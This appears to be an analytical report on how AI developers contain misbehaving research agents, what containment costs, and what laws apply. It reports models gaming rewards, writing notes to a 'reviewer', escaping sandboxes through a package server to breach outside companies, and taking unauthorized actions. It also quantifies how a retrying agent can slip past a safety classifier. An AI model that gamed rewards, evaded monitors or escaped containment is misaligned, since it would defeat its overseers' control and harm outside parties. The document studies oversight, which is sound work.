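The model is also evidence. OpenAI moved the suspect versions into restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. Keeping a dangerous model has risks, but a developer that deletes it can no longer rerun the incident to find out what prompted the behaviour.

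If a model is still in training, its developer can also undo the training that led to the misbehavior, which an employer can't do with an employee. In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview gaming its rewards and writing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned. The company discarded three days of training to return to a version that hadn't learned this behavior, then changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

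### One procedure for safety and security teams

A security team that finds an agent scanning the network will want to know which machines it reached and which passwords to change. A safety team will want to know why the model did it and whether other copies are likely to do the same. The developer needs both teams, because changing passwords won't correct behavior that training has rewarded, and an intruder's account will remain even if the training environment improves.

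Security staff might prefer to wipe a compromised machine immediately, while safety researchers might want to keep it running to see what the agent does next. The two teams need to agree beforehand on who decides, because the agent can keep acting while they discuss it.

According to OpenAI's report, agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company is adding a procedure for misalignment to its AI safety incident plan. The procedure is meant to specify which teams take part and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and allow a restart. Naming someone to approve the restart is particularly important because, in July, testing resumed two days after responders found the package server compromised.

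Anthropic's April account describes a looser process. Staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack, then weigh several factors to decide how much effort to put into investigating it. A major problem is more likely to get a large effort than a rare failure with no obvious route to serious harm. After investigating, staff may reverse the damage, search for similar cases and change the model's training. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model, and expected them to be less reliable when the evidence was ambiguous. People do most of the work, partly in person, which Anthropic considered an advantage because a model would find it harder to interfere with their conversations.

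Outsiders learn about most of this only when a company chooses to publish it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, describes a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing such cases. It was published with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside developers and test specific claims about their monitors. The first three claims are that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the company has good reason to trust them. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of such an evaluation with OpenAI.

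## What does containment cost researchers?

Much of the access that lets an agent cause damage also speeds up research. Restricting that access delays research, including some safety research, and takes staff time and computing power.

### What researchers give up

| What researchers use | Cost of restricting it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Work stops until somebody supplies a missing package | An internal package server, or automatic approval for packages a project already lists |
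| The live web | Agents can't look up current information or download data | Cached pages, with live access approved case by case |
| Shared storage | Separate runs repeat one another's work | A collaboration tool for agents working on the same task |
| Large jobs at short notice | A new kind of job waits for a security review | Training environments that reviewers have already certified |
| Agents that work for hours alone | Somebody has to stay and answer permission requests | Automatic review of risky actions |

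A substitute needs protection of its own, as OpenAI learned when its package server became the agents' way out.

Restrictions can also make the work impossible. The agents that first misused the server in May needed files they couldn't reach. Copying the files into the sandboxes beforehand would have taken somebody a little time and removed the agents' original reason for looking elsewhere.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance". Somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Researchers probably run into these problems more than most employees because they try new tools so often.

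Certifying training environments in advance shifts some of the waiting to a time when it is less disruptive. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required reviewers to re-certify every repaired environment before it was used in another training run. Researchers in a hurry can presumably use environments that have already passed, but they still have to wait for a reviewer if their idea needs a new one.

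### How carefully do people approve an agent's requests?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default for permission to write any file or run any shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated watching for these requests but skipping them seemed too dangerous to allow.

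Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they are more critical when a decision seems worth their attention.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly, in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

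The automated alternative, auto mode, sends risky actions to a classifier that can block them. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to just under 90%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer protecting a real training cluster might be more careful. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because an agent on a research cluster can easily make more than 50 requests.

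Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and what they were working on. Anthropic found that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this difference may partly reflect the same factors.

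In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about two in a session with 500 actions to review. The agent usually only has to retry after a wrong block. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure, a description that fits much of a research cluster.

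An agent that keeps trying is harder to stop. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo Research's synthetic examples of misconduct, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Auto mode sends the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, an agent would get one through about 20% of the time before three blocks and 77% of the time before 20. Apollo designed its examples to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work should be lower, but automatic approval still can't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

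Auto mode, the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, can still prevent expensive accidents. It stopped an agent there from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

### Delays, staff and computing power

The largest published costs are pauses in development.

| Developer | What it paused or delayed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to production training environments | About a month, starting in April |
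| Anthropic | Most new product features | During a security effort that most teams had completed by early summer |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
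| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

By the end of August, Anthropic had also resumed the hacking tests it stopped in July, including those run by outside partners.

About 150 product engineers moved to the security effort during the pause in product features. If they stayed two months on average, they spent about 25 years of engineering time on it. Some of Anthropic's researchers also temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

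Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

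OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from this work but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a team with a fixed amount of computing power for both running and monitoring models would have about 83% of it left for research.

Containment caused only some of this disruption. OpenAI also slowed down because Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking skill and because the company wanted stronger evidence that its models were aligned. Anthropic's month-long freeze was mainly meant to stop its training from rewarding bad behaviour.

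The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November affects pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main reasons were to improve model-weight security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, and that the delay may last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

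*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between pretraining runs. The announcement doesn't settle this, though moving so many staff would be a lot of effort just to disguise a routine gap.

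Forecasters expect the delay to have little effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is low partly because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

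The group expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's plans, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If Anthropic kept up these waits as AI took over more of the research, they would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

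These forecasts are highly uncertain, and they estimate the pace of AI progress rather than what Anthropic would lose. But they suggest that a developer can postpone its riskiest run for weeks without losing weeks of research. The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes such a delay will give society more time to prepare.

### Slower research or riskier shortcuts?

Strict controls can make a developer less safe if they delay safety research. OpenAI had to move workloads to new environments, including safety and alignment work, which it prioritized. The hacking tests that Anthropic suspended were also safety work, since they measure what a model can do before its release.

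Staff may also work around controls that interrupt them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half have written their own rules for approving commands in advance, and many of these rules allow almost anything. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. These figures come mostly from ordinary programmers, but researchers with deadlines have similar reasons to avoid interruptions.

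The incidents of 2026, by contrast, are evidence that developers had made access too easy. Sharing one credential and one package server among many runs was less trouble for OpenAI than giving each run its own, but these shortcuts later led to weeks of delay. Separating the runs earlier would almost certainly have caused less delay, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Hugging Face also had to repair its systems, though it had gained nothing from the shortcuts.

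Both concerns are justified, but they apply to different kinds of control. The workarounds are a response to controls that repeatedly require people to make decisions. The breaches exploited access that agents already had and could use without approval. A developer can reduce that access without adding approval requests by automatically giving each run a narrow, short-lived credential. Engineers have to build and maintain this system, but researchers don't have to think about it every few minutes. It would be better to save human approval for the few decisions that somebody has time to examine closely.

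### Who decides when research should wait?

During Anthropic's April effort, security work took priority over research and other work where necessary. OpenAI's new rules let responders stop a run even if its owner wants it to continue. It makes sense for someone other than the affected researcher to make this decision, because the researcher notices every delay but may never know which breaches the controls prevented.

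The decision also needs a standard for restarting. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that developers should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of choosing a fixed delay. Anthropic's exit criteria for the teams in its April effort were such a standard. But when a company sets its own standard and checks its own progress, outsiders can't easily tell whether it restarted because the network was safe or because a competitor was about to release a model.

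Competition makes long delays harder to accept. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. If two developers each delay a run by six weeks, neither loses its position, but a developer that delays alone falls six weeks behind, so each has a reason to continue.

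In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

In February, Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In mid-August, Anthropic said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had suspended some training and testing after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Both statements can be true because the company stopped particular tests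 and training environments, not all work on its best models.

Competition can also favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which encourages other companies to adopt them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the November delay was announced, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

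Containment fits the prisoner's dilemma less well than a general slowdown does. A developer that secures its cluster protects its own weights and training runs and avoids some of the delays that follow an incident, so it has a good reason to act even if its competitors don't. Self-interest probably won't produce enough containment, though, because some of the harm from an incident falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

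Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Ajeya Cotra of METR drew a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face investigation and told Sabin that companies need shared rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly". Common rules would make strict containment less of a competitive disadvantage if someone could check that every developer followed them.

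### Matching controls to risk

A developer can reduce delays for researchers by reserving its strictest controls for its most dangerous work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a month, and strict controls delay a job by two working days while light ones delay it by ten minutes. Using strict controls on every job would add 2,000 working days of delay. Using them on only the riskiest 5%, and light controls on the rest, would add about 120.

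OpenAI already does something like this. In August, it required its strictest safeguards for workloads involving Astra or models built for hacking, and for all other hacking-related work. Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation first.

Auto mode applies the same principle to individual actions. An agent can read files without a check because reading changes nothing. It can edit files within its project because people can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless a narrow rule allows them. One engineer in Anthropic's account of auto mode uses it for all coding but reviews each step when Claude's work affects other teams.

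The savings depend on judging the risk correctly, and a task's subject can be misleading. OpenAI's first message board grew out of routine training tasks that a reviewer would probably have placed in the lowest risk category. The tasks were dangerous because a capable model had access to a server that hacking tests also used.

A risk category should therefore depend on the model's abilities and on everything the workload can reach. Low-risk and high-risk jobs also need separate services, or the light controls could become a way around the strict ones. Researchers have an incentive to describe their projects as low-risk, so someone else should choose the category and review it whenever a project switches to a more capable model.

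## What do laws and company policies require?

California, New York and the European Union have laws that bear on how developers use their models internally, and the leading developers have published their own policies. Most of these laws and policies require a company to explain its precautions, but few specify which precautions it must take.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe them as substantially identical, and both cover developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead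 US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights. When deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, a developer must review whether its precautions are adequate.

State laws set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. California's definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model only where this could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to comparably large damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's law sets the damage threshold at more than $1 billion from one incident and lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the causes, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Stolen weights or a sabotaged training run would therefore count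 only if they created a material risk of harm on that scale.

The table compares the reporting duties in the two state laws with those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use? | Yes | Yes | Arguably, for companies that sign |
| Regular reports | Summary of risk assessments on internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Description of how the company uses the model and secures it |
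| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The public can read the frameworks but not most of the reports. According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 53 provides a confidential channel for the summaries and exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. New York also exempts its incident reports, so only the state can compare what a company has published with what it has reported.

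Both laws require a developer to follow its published plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. If a plan didn't mention shared credentials, for example, a developer could presumably keep sharing them without violating the plan.

The laws may also miss serious incidents. In New York, loss of control of a model and theft of its weights are reportable if they cause death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injury from the Hugging Face breach. California's law, SB 53, didn't cover the breach, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

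Fines under New York's RAISE Act go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law's main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Even for the smallest of these companies, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Pausing a training run for two weeks would probably cost much more, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pause. In November, the attorney general set up a dedicated team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027.

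Older laws may matter more. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If the court held a developer liable for its agents' break-ins, the developer would have a reason to contain its agents even if the break-ins hurt few people.

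### The European Code and models as insiders

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using the most capable general-purpose models. The Act doesn't specify whether "using" includes a developer's internal use, but the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, defines use to include use by the company that signs the Code. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

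Signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research. They must also tell the AI Office how they use the model to develop, oversee or test other models, which would cover much of the work agents now do inside these companies.

The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider. It requires companies to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Controls that assume the insider is a person, such as checks on staff laptops, would not be enough to meet this duty. Anthropic's protections for model weights do not cover the insiders with the most access. A signatory with that exclusion would also have to justify it if those insiders included agents.

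### Does the research exemption cover tests?

The AI Act doesn't apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market, according to SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, an unofficial copy of the text. The exemption doesn't clearly address the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which began as tests that were supposed to stay isolated but reached real companies.

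Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the exemption applies. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replies that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world.

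The European Commission has suggested two ways it could enforce the Act. It told MLex that internal use, including the companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October, an anonymous Commission official told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, Bot Mutiny reported. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

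The choice between these readings determines when the Act starts to cover an internal agent. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Act covers an agent that repairs training jobs as soon as the developer starts using it. If only an escape counts, a developer could run a badly contained test for months before the Act applied, although the prospect of a fine might encourage it to be careful.

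One of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, which weakens OpenAI's case for the exemption. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version of Sol with reduced safeguards, and that most of the agents ran on a research model it never meant to release. A court would have to decide whether a modified version of a released model still counts as released.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question soon. He told MLex that case-by-case assessment doesn't give companies legal certainty, and that the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to be broad. That seems right, since a developer has to design its test network before anyone knows whether an agent will escape from it.

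### The Commission's inquiries

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that European Commission officials were in talks with both companies on 31 July. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover.

It first used these powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported. MLex reported that it asked more than 30 companies. One question was whether they run their models in environments the models can't escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

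On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The experts worried that leading developers had inadequate security practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. By then, the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information.

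The Commission may open formal investigations next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

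Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be a more useful precedent than one based on the escapes alone, because the fault would lie in what the companies knew and did before the tests began. The same duty could then apply to a developer whose agents had not yet escaped.

### What the companies promise

The three largest Western developers all recognise in their safety policies that a model could act against its own developer. They differ much more in what they promise and in who can check whether they keep those promises.

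The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 is the most specific. It covers misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The evidence for this would probably include restrictions on access, code review, monitoring and tests of the models' behaviour.

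Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including at least any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of its risks. The company can change the precautions described in a report but must disclose any noteworthy change.

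Anthropic's own experts write the reports, and its chief executive and a designated officer approve them. At least 200 employees get a full copy and can raise concerns. Outside review is required only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

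Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached that threshold. One way to reach it is for AI to plausibly double the pace of progress. METR's October estimate of a similar doubling at Anthropic suggests the threshold may be near, although the policy uses a different measure of pace.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which Delaney and colleagues cite, calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks". This groups disloyal engineers with misaligned agents, as the insider-threat comparison does. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, describes possible safeguards for important internal uses where there is a "significant risk of the model undermining human control". Google DeepMind présents these as examples, so they commit it to less than a fixed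 list of controls would.

Neither passage gives outsiders a way to check what the company does. METR and Redwood Research staff have examined OpenAI's monitoring, but only with its permission. Outside review is much less dependable when a developer can decline it than when a law or a binding policy requires it.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for this kind of gap in all three companies' published policies, and in risk reports and regulations. They couldn't identify who assesses catastrophic risk and writes the quarterly summaries, who reports incidents, or who can pause or restrict a model's use. They found a named authority for expanding a model's deployment but none for reducing it. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, and Anthropic does name the people who approve its risk reports. But if outsiders don't know who is responsible for pausing a model, they can't easily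 ask afterwards why it wasn't paused.

### A proposal for internal risk reports

In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard report on internal model use that a developer could submit in California, New York and the EU. In it, the developer would argue that a model is safe enough to use inside the company, and would include the strongest arguments against that conclusion. The developer would cover misbehaviour by models and by people separately, answering the same three questions about each.

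| | Evidence about an agent | Evidence about an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Hacking skill, ability to hide its reasoning | Extra help from internal models in making weapons |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems unobserved, past cheating | Background checks, security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, results of attempts to defeat the monitors | Number of people with access to weights |

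Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. The argument that a model lacks the opportunity is strongest when the developer keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. They think motive will eventually matter most, because a model may one day have both the ability and the access to do serious harm.

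A model would need a report if it were riskier than anything the developer had released, for example because it was more capable or had fewer safeguards. Both OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack would probably have needed one. The developer would have to provide an update within 14 days of a major change in risk or an unforeseen incident, about half the time Anthropic allows itself. Otherwise, it would report every three months.

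Regulators would receive the section on human insiders as a confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues argue that details of how a company vets staff, grants access and monitors activity could help a malicious employee. They consider the section on misbehaving models more suitable for a public summary.

That division is hard to maintain when the same controls apply to employees and agents. Delaney and colleagues recognise that a misbehaving model might also read the public summary, and would let companies redact it for that reason. It might be simpler to divide the material by how useful it would be to an attacker, whether human or AI. The public could still learn that a control exists, who is responsible for it and when someone last tested it, while regulators would receive the details of its weaknesses.

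Confidential reports are useful only if the regulator has staff who can judge them. According to The Next Web, the EU unit that enforces the rules on frontier models had 36 people when its powers took effect.
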